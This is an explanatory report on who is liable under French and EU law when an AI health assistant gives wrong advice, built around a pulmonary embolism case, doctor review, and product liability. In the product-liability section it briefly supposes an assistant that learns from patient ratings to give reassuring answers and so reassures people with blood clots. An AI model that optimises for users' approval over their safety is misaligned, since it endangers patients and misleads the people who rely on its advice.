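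The test used written cases, so no real patient could answer questions or ignore the advice. The 960 responses came from only 60 underlying cases, which makes the evidence weaker than 960 separate cases would be, and OpenAI may have improved the product since. Even so, the test shows a weakness in overall scores like Alan's 95%. If 2% of the people who write to an assistant have an emergency, the assistant could underestimate half of those emergencies and still judge urgency correctly in 99% of conversations. A regulator therefore needs separate figures for the dangerous cases.

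The results were more encouraging when Google tried its conversational system AMIE on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it, but never had to. Three times, the doctor added something, such as advice on when to seek emergency care.

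Ninety-eight of these patients attended their appointment. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis among its suggestions for 90% of them and put it first for 56%. Doctors who did not know the source of each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the clinic's staff. They rated the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money.

The patients were at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. There was no control group, and 52 of the 98 final diagnoses were not based on a diagnostic test. Above all, each patient spoke to the supervising doctor straight after the chat and had an appointment with a clinician within days. The study supports using AI to prepare for a consultation, but provides much less evidence about an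 assistant whose answer may be the only advice a patient gets.

### Whether reviewing doctors catch the errors

Review can fail because the doctor has no time to read the AI's output. In the Boston study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

Google has also tested a stricter arrangement in which a doctor must approve the advice before the patient sees it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a version of AMIE questioned actors playing patients but withheld any diagnosis or advice. It then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor could edit both, and decided whether to send the message or follow up with the patient directly. Two comparison groups, one of early-career doctors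 and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job as the AI.

AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the 60 scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the other group. The reviewing doctors accepted AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits did not improve the quality of its diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%.

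The 93.3% without improvement overstates the problem because it includes diagnoses that were already right. The 21.7% is more concerning because it suggests that a doctor's changes can remove correct information. However, Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected details the AI had invented. They also warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who had no special training for this unusual way of working. Each review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, which is a moderate saving for an operator.

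During the system's development, three raters used a written definition to mark which of 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations contained individual medical advice. They agreed only 80% of the time. An operator therefore cannot assume that a court or an automatic filter will draw the line between information and advice where the operator does.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, also finds that adding a doctor does not guarantee a better result. It reviews three randomised trials with doctors. Access to AI improved the doctors' main results in two of them, but doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

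A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closest to a doctor's review of a chat message. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, according to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Medical Economics reports that all but one "sent" at least one reply that still contained an error. The study was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients. But these doctors were reviewing replies before they were sent, which is the arrangement that should protect patients best. A doctor could therefore review a message telling the woman to stretch and rest, and still approve it.

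In real clinics, doctors discard or edit many AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all drafts before sending them. Errors and unnecessary detail are among the reasons, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Heavy editing shows that doctors engage with the drafts, but they may still miss dangerous errors, because a doctor can shorten a message without correcting its mistakes.

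### Why doctors accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

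Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. That is an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger.

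References can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

When doctors had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, those who thought that no source supported the AI kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source supported it kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the doctors' opinions of the sources at random, so a third factor, such as the difficulty of the question, may explain part of the gap. The result still matters to any operator that plans to show reviewers the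 AI's sources as a safeguard.

The doctors in these trials used AI to reach their own conclusions, whereas Alan's reviewers look for faults in a finished reply. Reviewers also know that a reply flagged by the filter may be wrong, which should make automation bias less likely. Replies in the random sample have no flag, and a reviewer who has just read dozens of good answers may expect the next one to be good too. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to see in both flagged and random replies. If Mo never asked about the swelling, the conversation may look sensible to someone who reads it quickly.

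### What a regulator or a court can use

An average error rate is useful to regulators because they judge a product as a whole. The ANSM or a notified body could ask how often an assistant fails to refer patients with suspected clots, and whether that rate is acceptable given the benefits. For Mo, the most important unknown is how many of the dangerous replies the filter clears, as a share of the total. The published studies do not give this figure.

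Alan could estimate that share from its random sample, but only if the reviewers recognise dangerous replies. If Mo sends a million replies and 1,000 of them are dangerous, a 0.5% sample will contain 5,000 replies, about five of them dangerous. If the reviewers notice only three, Alan will estimate 600 dangerous replies instead of 1,000. Alan could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by slipping replies with known errors into their work, much as Biro and colleagues did, and then correct its estimate.

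A court hearing an injured patient's claim has to decide what happened to one person. Even if Alan proved that Mo refers 98% of suspected clots correctly, the woman told to stretch and rest could be among the other 2%. A low rate would not prove her case either, because Mo may have answered her correctly, or she may have ignored its advice. Studies of over-reliance could help her show that an operator had reason to doubt its doctors' review, but they would not help her show that the doctor who read her conversation was careless.

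To decide whether the answer caused her injury, the court would need to know what she typed, what Mo replied and when, and whether anyone corrected it. It would also need to consider whether she would otherwise have seen a doctor, and whether treatment at that point would have prevented the clot from reaching her lung. The conversation log, her medical records and an expert's opinion on her case would be more useful than any clinical trial.

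## Liability for fault: the doctor, the employer and the service

Suppose a woman writes to her insurer's AI assistant one evening. Her left calf has hurt since a long flight, and she now gets out of breath on the stairs. The assistant replies at once that she has probably strained a muscle and should rest. Twelve minutes later a doctor reads the exchange and approves the answer. The next morning she collapses with a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled from her leg to her lung. She survives with lasting injuries, and a court values her losses, including lost earnings, at €400,000.

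There seems to be no published French judgment yet on an AI's medical advice, so a court would start from the rules it applies to human errors. In *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin*, Béroujon (2026), a judge at the administrative court of Bordeaux, does not expect doctors' use of AI to require fundamentally different rules, although looking for a doctor's fault in practice may change what doctors, experts and judges do.

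### What counts as fault

The main rule is Article L1142-1 of the Public Health Code. According to French Business Law's *Article L1142-1 of the French Public Health Code*, it covers health professionals and any "establishment, service or organisation" in which individual acts of prevention, diagnosis or care take place. They are liable for harm caused by those acts only if they were at fault. Defective health products and hospital infections have their own rules.

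A wrong diagnosis is not automatically a fault. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a doctor is at fault if she disregards what medical science had established at the time, or misreads the symptoms in light of that knowledge. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, applied this distinction in the case of a patient who died of cancer after a doctor had left out an essential routine examination. AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, 1ère chambre civile, 30 septembre 2010, n°09-68.372* (2010) quotes the judgment, which excuses errors caused by complex symptoms but not those caused by negligence.

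The doctor in the embolism case could hardly argue that the symptoms were complex, because calf pain with new breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign. A careful doctor would have told the patient to call 15. The doctor could not examine her through a chat, which was a reason to send her to someone who could. HAS's *Téléconsultation* (2022) describes a nine-year-old whose general practitioner saw him twice by video before he reached hospital with appendicitis and peritonitis. One of the causes HAS lists is that remote care did not suit his condition.

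The patient must prove the fault, the harm and the causal link between them. If she still has the conversation, she can show what she typed and what she was told. She will find it harder to establish how long the doctor spent on it or how many other conversations were waiting. Before suing, she can ask a judge under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure to order the operator to hand over such records. In October 2024, the Cour de cassation held that if the file contains too little information for the patient to check whether the care was appropriate, the professional must prove that it was.

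In practice, much depends on the expert report. The court appoints a doctor, who hears both sides, says whether the care met the standard, assesses the patient's disability and estimates how much difference better care would have made. The judge need not follow the report but usually has no other medical opinion of equal weight. An expert in lung disease can easily say that "rest" was the wrong advice but may not be able to tell whether the company had tested its AI properly, so the court might also need a software expert.

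### Loss of chance

Even with the right advice, the patient might have suffered the same harm, because she might have ignored the advice or the treatment might have failed. French courts therefore compensate her for the lost chance of avoiding that harm, as a percentage of the total damage.

Suppose the expert thinks there was an 80% chance that she would have seen a correction at 10:12 and gone to hospital. Treatment that night would have raised her chance of avoiding lasting harm by 50 percentage points. The lost chance is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and 40% of €400,000 is €160,000. Courts generally choose a single percentage without showing the arithmetic. In the cancer case, it was also 40%.

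The timing of the review affects the value of the chance lost through the doctor's mistake. If she had already put her phone away, she might have had only a 30% chance of seeing a written correction. The doctor's mistake would then have deprived her of a 15% chance, worth €60,000. The AI's mistake would still have deprived her of a 40% chance, because she was reading when it replied. A court would probably also ask whether a careful doctor would have telephoned her.

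Patients who lost only a chance of a better outcome cannot recover full compensation. *La réparation nécessairement partielle en cas de perte de chance* (2013) discusses a general practitioner who missed a slipped disc that was pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine. The doctor's insurer offered compensation for a 33% loss of chance. The patient refused and went to court, where the judges in Angers held the doctor liable for all of the damage. The Cour de cassation overturned that part of the decision on 10 April 2013 (no. 12-17.631).

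On causation, however, the courts are fairly generous to patients. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pour la Cour de cassation, presque toutes les fautes médicales méritent indemnisation* reports that in June 2017 the Cour de cassation rejected a clinic's argument that the parents of a disabled child had not proved that a midwife's slow reaction caused the disability. The court's reason was that it was not certain that the child would have been disabled anyway. It reasoned similarly in the case of a patient who died of complications of flu after a late admission to hospital (AP-HP, *Cour de cassation, chambre civile, 14 octobre 2010, n°09-69.195*, 2010). The operator's best defence on causation would therefore be an expert who is sure that the embolism would have done the same damage whatever anyone had told the patient.

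### Three versions of the case

The table shows who would probably be liable if the doctor approved the answer, had not yet looked at it, or was never involved.

| What happened | An independent doctor | The employer of a salaried doctor | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor approved "rest" | Liable for the doctor's own fault | Liable in the doctor's place | Also liable if poor organisation contributed |
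| The doctor had not yet looked | Liable only if the doctor neglected a case already assigned | Liable for the same neglect | Liable if the review was badly organised or broke a promise to the patient |
| No doctor was involved | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if it was careless in designing, testing or running the service |

#### The doctor approved the answer

An operator is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the doctor only checked a message and never treated anyone, because by approving "rest" the doctor accepted that the patient did not need urgent care. *Conseil téléphonique vu par une avocate* (2019), a lawyer's talk to infectious disease specialists, warns that doctors can be liable for advice by telephone or email even if they never see the patient and someone else writes the prescription. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *RCP, contrat, rémunération* reports that a doctor at the emergency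 dispatch service in Bordeaux was held to account for missing a ruptured aorta.

If the doctor is independent, the doctor's insurer would compensate the patient. If the doctor is salaried, the employer would. Patients of a public hospital must sue the hospital in the administrative courts, as Ayache (2024), a hospital lawyer, points out. In Alan's case, the patient would first have to find out who employs the doctor, because Alan Tech operates Mo but its terms describe the human chat as part of "Alan Clinic".

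The operator can be liable alongside the doctor. If it gave one doctor sixty conversations an hour to review, a court could find that the way it organised the work contributed to the mistake. The patient could then claim the full €160,000 from either of them, and the court would divide the cost between them according to each one's fault.

Lawyers disagree about whether a careful doctor is liable when her AI is faulty. Béroujon writes that the doctor answers to the patient for a defect in the AI, because the patient has no part in the doctor's contract with the supplier. But on 12 July 2012 the Cour de cassation held that care providers who use another company's device are liable only for their own fault. The disagreement does not affect the embolism case, because the doctor was careless to approve "rest". It would matter if the AI had shown her a summary that left out the breathlessness.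 If she had no reason to doubt that summary, she might not be at fault, though a court could ask why she had not read the patient's own words.

#### The doctor had not yet looked

If the patient collapses while the AI's reply is still waiting for review, a doctor who has never seen the message cannot have misjudged it. She could still be at fault for not reading it if the system had assigned it to her and she had time to do so.

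AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, 6 octobre 2011, n°10-21.212* (2011) concerns a doctor whose patient told her twice that he had trouble with his sight. She refused to bring his appointment forward and did not send him to a colleague. The court held that a full diary did not excuse her, because doctors must keep room for urgent cases. Unlike that doctor, a reviewer who has not opened a message does not know that anyone needs help. The ruling therefore applies more strongly to the operator, which decides how many reviewers are on duty and whether the word "breathless" moves a message to the top of the list.

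The patient could also sue for breach of contract. Alan commits in its *Mo Beta Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) to providing Mo with "reasonable care and diligence". A court would probably read Alan's 15-minute target for reviewing flagged replies as a promise to make a serious effort, so one late review would not prove a breach. Records showing that reviews regularly took an hour and that Alan had not hired anyone to fix this would be much better evidence.

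If she had collapsed after ten minutes, the review would not have been late, and she would have to base her claim on the AI's answer and on the operator's decision to send it before a doctor had seen it.

#### No doctor was involved

If Alan's filter cleared the reply, or an operator launched an assistant with no medical review, there is no doctor to sue and the patient's claim is against the operator. It is uncertain whether Article L1142-1 applies to that claim.

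The wording is broad enough to include an operator. It refers to any service or organisation in which individual acts of diagnosis or care take place, and the AI advised one woman about her own leg. In its patient terms of April 2026, Doctolib instead describes itself as a "simple intermediary" that does not provide care. An operator can also argue that only a professional can perform an act of diagnosis. That argument is probably stronger than Doctolib's, because a court decides what a company does from the facts, not from the company's description of itself.

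An operator that shows it is not a care provider must still defend the patient's claim under the ordinary rules of the Civil Code. If the patient proves that it is one, the court will have found that a company without doctors was carrying out acts of diagnosis. A prosecutor could use that finding in a case of illegal practice of medicine, which gives the operator a strong reason to settle before judgment.

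The patient would have to prove fault under either set of rules. Under the Civil Code, the court would compare the operator with a careful company offering the same service. The operator would find it hard to defend launching a health assistant without testing it on calf pain with breathlessness, or leaving it in service after receiving similar complaints. But an operator that had tested the assistant thoroughly could argue that every such system sometimes fails, as every doctor does. One wrong answer would not prove that the operator was careless. The patient might do better under product liability, which does not require proof of fault.

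### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance helps ensure that a judgment for €160,000 can be paid. French Business Law's *Article L1142-2* requires liability insurance for independent health professionals, health establishments and any other company that carries out prevention, diagnosis or care. It also requires it for producers and suppliers of many health products used in such work. The employer's policy covers salaried doctors who act within the limits of their job. An independent doctor's policy must cover at least €8 million per claim, far more than the embolism case would cost.

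A professional without insurance risks a €45,000 fine, and an establishment five times as much, according to AP-HP's *L'indemnisation des accidents médicaux*. Professionals can also face disciplinary action. If two insurers refuse them, they can ask a public body, the Bureau central de tarification, to set a premium at which an insurer must cover them.

An operator without doctors may argue that it does not provide care and so does not need insurance. If uninsured, a large company could pay the patient from its own funds, but a small one might go bankrupt. If the operator's assistant were legally a medical device, the operator would probably need insurance anyway, as the producer of a health product.

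Doctors who review AI answers should check that their insurance policy covers it. Some insurers had already raised premiums for doctors who consult remotely, which led a deputy to question the government. In the reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the minister said that teleconsultation is not supposed to be riskier than seeing a patient in person, partly because the doctor decides whether it suits the case. A doctor who reviews an AI's answers does not decide this, because the patient has already received advice by chat. An insurer could therefore reasonably charge more to cover reviewing AI answers than to cover teleconsultation.

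### The no-fault scheme

France also compensates some victims of medical accidents when nobody was at fault. The Office national d'indemnisation des accidents médicaux (ONIAM) pays them from public funds. The harm must result directly from an act of prevention, diagnosis or care, and must be abnormal given the patient's condition and its likely course.

The harm from the accident must also be serious. The government has set the threshold at more than 24% permanent disability, within the 25% maximum allowed by Article L1142-1. A patient also qualifies if, for at least six months in a row or within a year, the accident keeps her off work or causes a temporary loss of at least half her functional capacity. ONIAM can make exceptions for people who can never return to their previous job or whose lives have been particularly badly disrupted.

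The woman with the embolism would probably not qualify even if she met these thresholds, because the clot that harmed her came from an illness that nobody treated. ONIAM would have a better reason to pay if she had gone to hospital in time, received the correct blood thinner and then suffered a rare bleed in the brain. So if a court found that the AI's answer was wrong but that nobody had been careless, ONIAM would be unlikely to compensate her.

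Patients who blame someone for their injury can also use the scheme. Regional conciliation and compensation commissions take cases that meet the same thresholds of seriousness. They arrange a free expert report and give an opinion, normally within six months, on who should pay. If a commission finds a professional at fault, the professional's insurer has four months to make an offer, and ONIAM can pay if the insurer refuses. The patient with the slipped disc went to a commission first, which led to the 33% offer. A patient whose only claim is against an AI operator may not have access to this procedure, because the commissions deal with care and the operator would argue that it provides none.

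### Disciplinary and criminal cases

The Ordre des médecins can discipline the approving doctor whether or not anyone pays compensation. Article R4127-69 of the ethics code makes each doctor responsible for her own decisions and actions. *Confiance excessive dans les chatbots génératifs, l'indépendance du médecin est-elle en péril* (Santiago and Le Coz, 2025) cites a decision by the Ordre's national disciplinary chamber of 24 June 2015 (no. 12118). A 28-month-old child had died after a doctor relied entirely on a blood-oxygen monitor and did not check whether the child was breathing. The monitor was much simpler than a language model, but the doctor's mistake was similar to approving an AI's conclusion without looking at the symptoms.

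The criminal courts may also become involved. If the patient dies, a prosecutor could consider manslaughter, which carries up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. If she survives but cannot lead a normal life for more than three months, the offence is unintentional injury, which carries up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

In 2010 a general practitioner suspected the same disease, a pulmonary embolism, in a 23-year-old pharmacy student and sent her to hospital in Guéret with a letter that said so. She died, and nobody had read the letter. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Décès aux urgences de Guéret* reports that a criminal court gave the former head of the emergency department a two-year suspended sentence. A doctor who approves "rest" would likewise have had the crucial information, the patient's breathlessness, in writing in front of her.

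A criminal conviction is harder to obtain than compensation. The prosecutor must prove that the fault certainly contributed to the death or injury, so a 40% lost chance is not enough. Individuals who caused harm only indirectly, such as the manager who planned the reviewers' shifts, are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed someone to a particularly serious danger that they must have known about. Companies do not have this protection and can be convicted for ordinary negligence by their directors or representatives, so in theory the operator is easier to convict than its managers.

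Such cases have been rare so far. A family filed a manslaughter complaint against a doctor over the death of a man a week after a teleconsultation. But Nicolas Gombault of MACSF, which insures doctors, said in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pas d'explosion des litiges avec la téléconsultation* that remote care had not led to a surge in disputes.

### Clauses that shift responsibility

Operators try to limit their liability through their terms of use. Alan requires members to accept the risks of relying on Mo. Doctolib states that its personalised health recommendations are not medical advice and that users alone are responsible for decisions about their health. Separate terms take precedence for its "health companion" services, so the terms for the new assistant may differ. Synapse Medicine's chatbot is meant mainly for professionals but is also open to patients, who remain responsible for how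 they use it under the *Conditions générales d'utilisation MedGPT*.

These clauses would probably not stop the woman with the embolism from claiming compensation. Article R212-1 of the Consumer Code bans terms that remove or reduce a consumer's right to compensation when a business breaks its obligations, and courts treat such terms as if they did not exist. Doctolib's terms also exempt death and serious physical injury from their limits on liability.

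The clauses may still give an operator some limited help. A court can reduce compensation if the patient's own carelessness contributed to the harm. If the app had told her to call 15 for breathlessness and she had ignored it, the operator could ask for a reduction. The operator would find it much harder to blame her for resting when the AI told her to rest. A court would give less weight to a line about emergencies in the terms of use than to the answer on her screen.

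Other clauses shift responsibility to doctors. Doctolib sells practices an AI that answers their telephones. Its terms warn that the AI may invent information, and they make the practice solely responsible for checking that information. Such a clause can determine whether Doctolib or the doctor bears the cost. It cannot bind an injured patient in the same way, because she can hold each company to its own duties towards her.

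How much of the cost an operator can pass on also depends on whether its reviewers are employees or independent doctors. French labour law lets an employer recover money from an employee only if the employee meant to harm the employer, so a company with salaried doctors would normally have to pay the €160,000 itself or claim on its insurance. A company that uses independent doctors can ask them to reimburse it under their contracts. This gives an operator a financial reason to prefer independent reviewers, although it has more control over the training and working hours of employees.

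### How much to blame the reviewing doctor

Santiago and Le Coz argue that doctors make the medical decision and must answer for it, even if the algorithm's design is flawed. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, likewise describes AI in French law as a support tool and doctors as liable for errors from misusing it. This is good for patients, because if "the AI suggested it" were a defence, a doctor could approve any AI advice without being liable for it, and a patient who trusted the doctor would have nobody to hold responsible.

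However, the operator designed the service, not the reviewing doctor. The operator chose the model, the time limit and the number of conversations per doctor, and decided that the patient would read the answer first. Santiago and Le Coz suggest that doctors avoid over-reliance by consulting a chatbot only in complex cases. In a review service, the AI instead answers every patient and the doctor then looks for the rare mistake. When most doctors miss such mistakes in tests, it is unfair to treat each miss as one person's carelessness.

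A court would not necessarily excuse the doctor for that reason. It asks what a careful doctor would have done, and a common mistake can still be careless. But the same test results would help prove that the operator was at fault, since a company that relies on human review should know how often reviewers fail. In the embolism case, it would probably be fair to hold both liable and give the operator the larger share if the doctor had only a minute or two to read the conversation.

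The law allows that result but does not guarantee it. The patient can most easily sue the doctor, whose mistake is clear and whose insurance is compulsory. If the doctor's insurer will pay her in full, she has no financial reason to spend years proving that the operator's review system was badly designed. That insurer would then have to decide whether to bring the operator into the case and ask for its records. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. If the insurer decides that €160,000 is not worth litigating over, the operator pays nothing and can leave its review system as it is.

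## Liability for a defective product: the manufacturer and the model supplier

Product liability would let the woman with the embolism sue the operator without proving that anyone was careless. She would have to prove her injury, a defect in the assistant and a causal link between them. France has had such rules since 1998, and a new EU directive extends them to software and AI. But EU law has not settled whether wrong advice from an AI is a product defect.

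### The existing rules in the Civil Code

Legal 500's *France* describes Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code as the main basis for claims over defective products. They come from a 1985 EU directive. A producer is liable whether or not it has a contract with the victim, and "producer" includes the maker of a component and any company that puts its own name on the product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and the date it went into circulation. Meeting official standards is not a defence, so a certificate from a notified body would not by itself protect an operator.

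The Code covers any movable good. It mentions electricity but does not mention software, though the government told Parliament in 1998 that the rules included it. An operator could still argue that a patient using an app receives a service, not a good.

### What the new directive adds

Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product. Under its preamble, this includes AI systems and programs that run on a remote server, so the patient need not have downloaded anything. The directive excludes free, open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business, but it covers an assistant that comes free with an insurance policy.

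A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity, recalls, the needs of the product's users and how the product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. Suppose an assistant learned from patients' ratings that they prefer reassuring answers, and began to reassure people with blood clots. Its manufacturer could not use the learning as a defence because, under the preamble, manufacturers are liable for harm from unexpected behaviour that their design made possible. The release of a newer model that recognises more clots does not by itself make the old one defective. The preamble also states that warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a "not medical advice" notice gives the manufacturer little protection.

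The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If an assistant wrongly told a man that he probably had cancer and he developed depression, he could claim for the depression but not for a week of worry. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal files. In the parliamentary question *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, Houlié lists what it excludes, including purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. A patient whose assistant sent her to an expensive clinic unnecessarily could not recover the fee under the directive. The woman with the embolism could claim lost earnings because they result from her injury.

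The new rules on evidence are likely to matter most in practice. Kowalski's (2026) *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, written for the Paris bar, counts them among the directive's most significant contributions. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the claimant, such as her medical records.

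The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the claimant has established a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant has shown that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

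Breaches of device law could therefore help a patient's claim. If an assistant needed certification and had none, its operator would probably argue that the missing certificate was a formality unrelated to the disputed answer. The patient would have a stronger argument if they could show that the operator never carried out the clinical evaluation, because that evaluation might have exposed the fault.

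A manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence will be hard to use for missed emergencies, because researchers have already found them in a consumer health chatbot. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless software, an update or a missing safety update under its control caused the defect.

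A claimant has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market or was last substantially modified. For injuries that take a long time to appear, the limit is 25 years.

### France's late transposition

France appears set to miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for transposing the Product Liability Directive. In *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, Rossi and Morales (2026) found that France had taken no legislative step by the end of 2025 and thought a delay was realistic. The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris bar in January 2026. In October, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) still described the directive as awaiting transposition.

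On 3 December, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported that Parliament had still not adopted the previous bill adapting French law to EU law, and that the government had filed a new one with 52 articles. Vie publique's official file, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, dates from 25 November. The new bill's title includes consumer and health law, so the bill could cover product liability, but Parliament could hardly pass it in two weeks.

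The European Commission can respond with a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to reply. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that France received one in September over electricity market rules. The Commission can then go to the Court of Justice, as Le Monde Informatique reports that it did when France failed to transpose the cybersecurity directive NIS 2, but neither step compensates patients.

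Until France legislates, a patient suing Alan or Doctolib must rely on the existing articles of the Civil Code, interpreted in line with the directive where possible. The table shows how far those articles could support her claim.

| Point | What the directive adds | Could a French court reach the same result without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Expressly a product | Probably, because "movable good" is a broad term. |
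| Learning after sale | A factor in deciding whether there is a defect | Yes. Courts already consider all the circumstances. |
| Disclosure | The court can order it once a claim is plausible | Largely. French judges can already order a party to produce documents. |
| Presumptions | The court must presume a defect or causation in set cases | Partly. Judges can infer facts from serious and consistent evidence, but the Code places the burden of proof on the victim. |
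| Faults that arise after launch | The manufacturer is liable if it still controls the software | Doubtful. The Code exempts producers whose product was probably sound when it went into circulation. |
| Injuries that appear late | Up to 25 years to claim | No. The Code sets a limit of ten years. |

The liability gap for faults that arise after launch is the most serious for patients, because operators often change their assistants. A claimant could try to avoid this gap by arguing that each major version is a new product.

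Patients are in a stronger position against public bodies than against private operators. If a public hospital developed its own assistant, an injured patient could rely directly on the directive's sufficiently precise provisions, because a state body cannot benefit from the state's delay in transposing them. A patient who lost against a private operator could sue the French state for failing to transpose the directive, but this would be a second case after an already long first one. She would have to prove that she would have received compensation if the state had transposed the directive on time.

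Kowalski notes that the draft law did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm, lost data or makers of software components. Omitting component makers matters less than it seems, since the Code already treats them as producers.

### An assistant from 2024 and one from 2027

The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so Doctolib's assistant would fall under the new rules and Mo would stay under the old ones. Two patients who received the same wrong answer on the same day could therefore have different rights, depending on which assistant they used.

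Mo would move to the new rules if Alan substantially modified it after the deadline. If product safety law sets no threshold for the product, a modification is substantial when it changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes its nature. Alan's switch from reviewing every message to reviewing mainly flagged ones does not count because it came before the deadline. Adopting a new language model in 2027 might count. Alan could reply that it had always planned to replace Mo's models, so a patient's lawyer should ask for the original risk assessment.

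Doctolib may also be able to argue that the old rules apply, because it has been testing its assistant for months with 400,000 users, and a company can place a product on the market without charging for it. In *O'Byrne* (C-127/04), a 2006 case about a vaccine, the Court of Justice held that a product enters circulation when it leaves production and enters a marketing process in the form offered to the public. A limited test does not fit that description well, and the version released in January may differ from the one tested, but the number of users makes the argument at least plausible.

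### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

In June 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that wrong health advice in a printed newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product, so the publisher was not liable without fault (summarised in *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice*, 2021). At the end of 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

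The Court treated the advice as a service, whereas product liability covers goods. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered by the product liability* reports that the Court also found the advice "unrelated to the printed newspaper", which was only its medium. A 2021 barristers' note from 2TG, *Is advice in a newspaper a product?*, explains that a defect must lie in characteristics inherent in the product. The reader could still have sued under other rules, such as liability for fault.

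An operator can argue that the reasoning in *Krone* fits its assistant. The software received a message, processed it and displayed a readable reply, but the content of that reply hurt the patient. Courthouse News quotes the Court as saying that the advice in *Krone* "concerns the use of another physical item", and the advice to the embolism patient likewise concerned her leg, not the app. The new directive's preamble also supports the operator, because it excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. Without a limit of this kind, a mistake on any website could lead to liability without fault.

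The patient can reply that the newspaper accurately printed a mistake made by its columnist. In the embolism case, the software, not a human author, misinterpreted her symptoms and produced the advice to rest. Its tendency to make such errors is inherent in the product, as a faulty sensor is in a thermometer.

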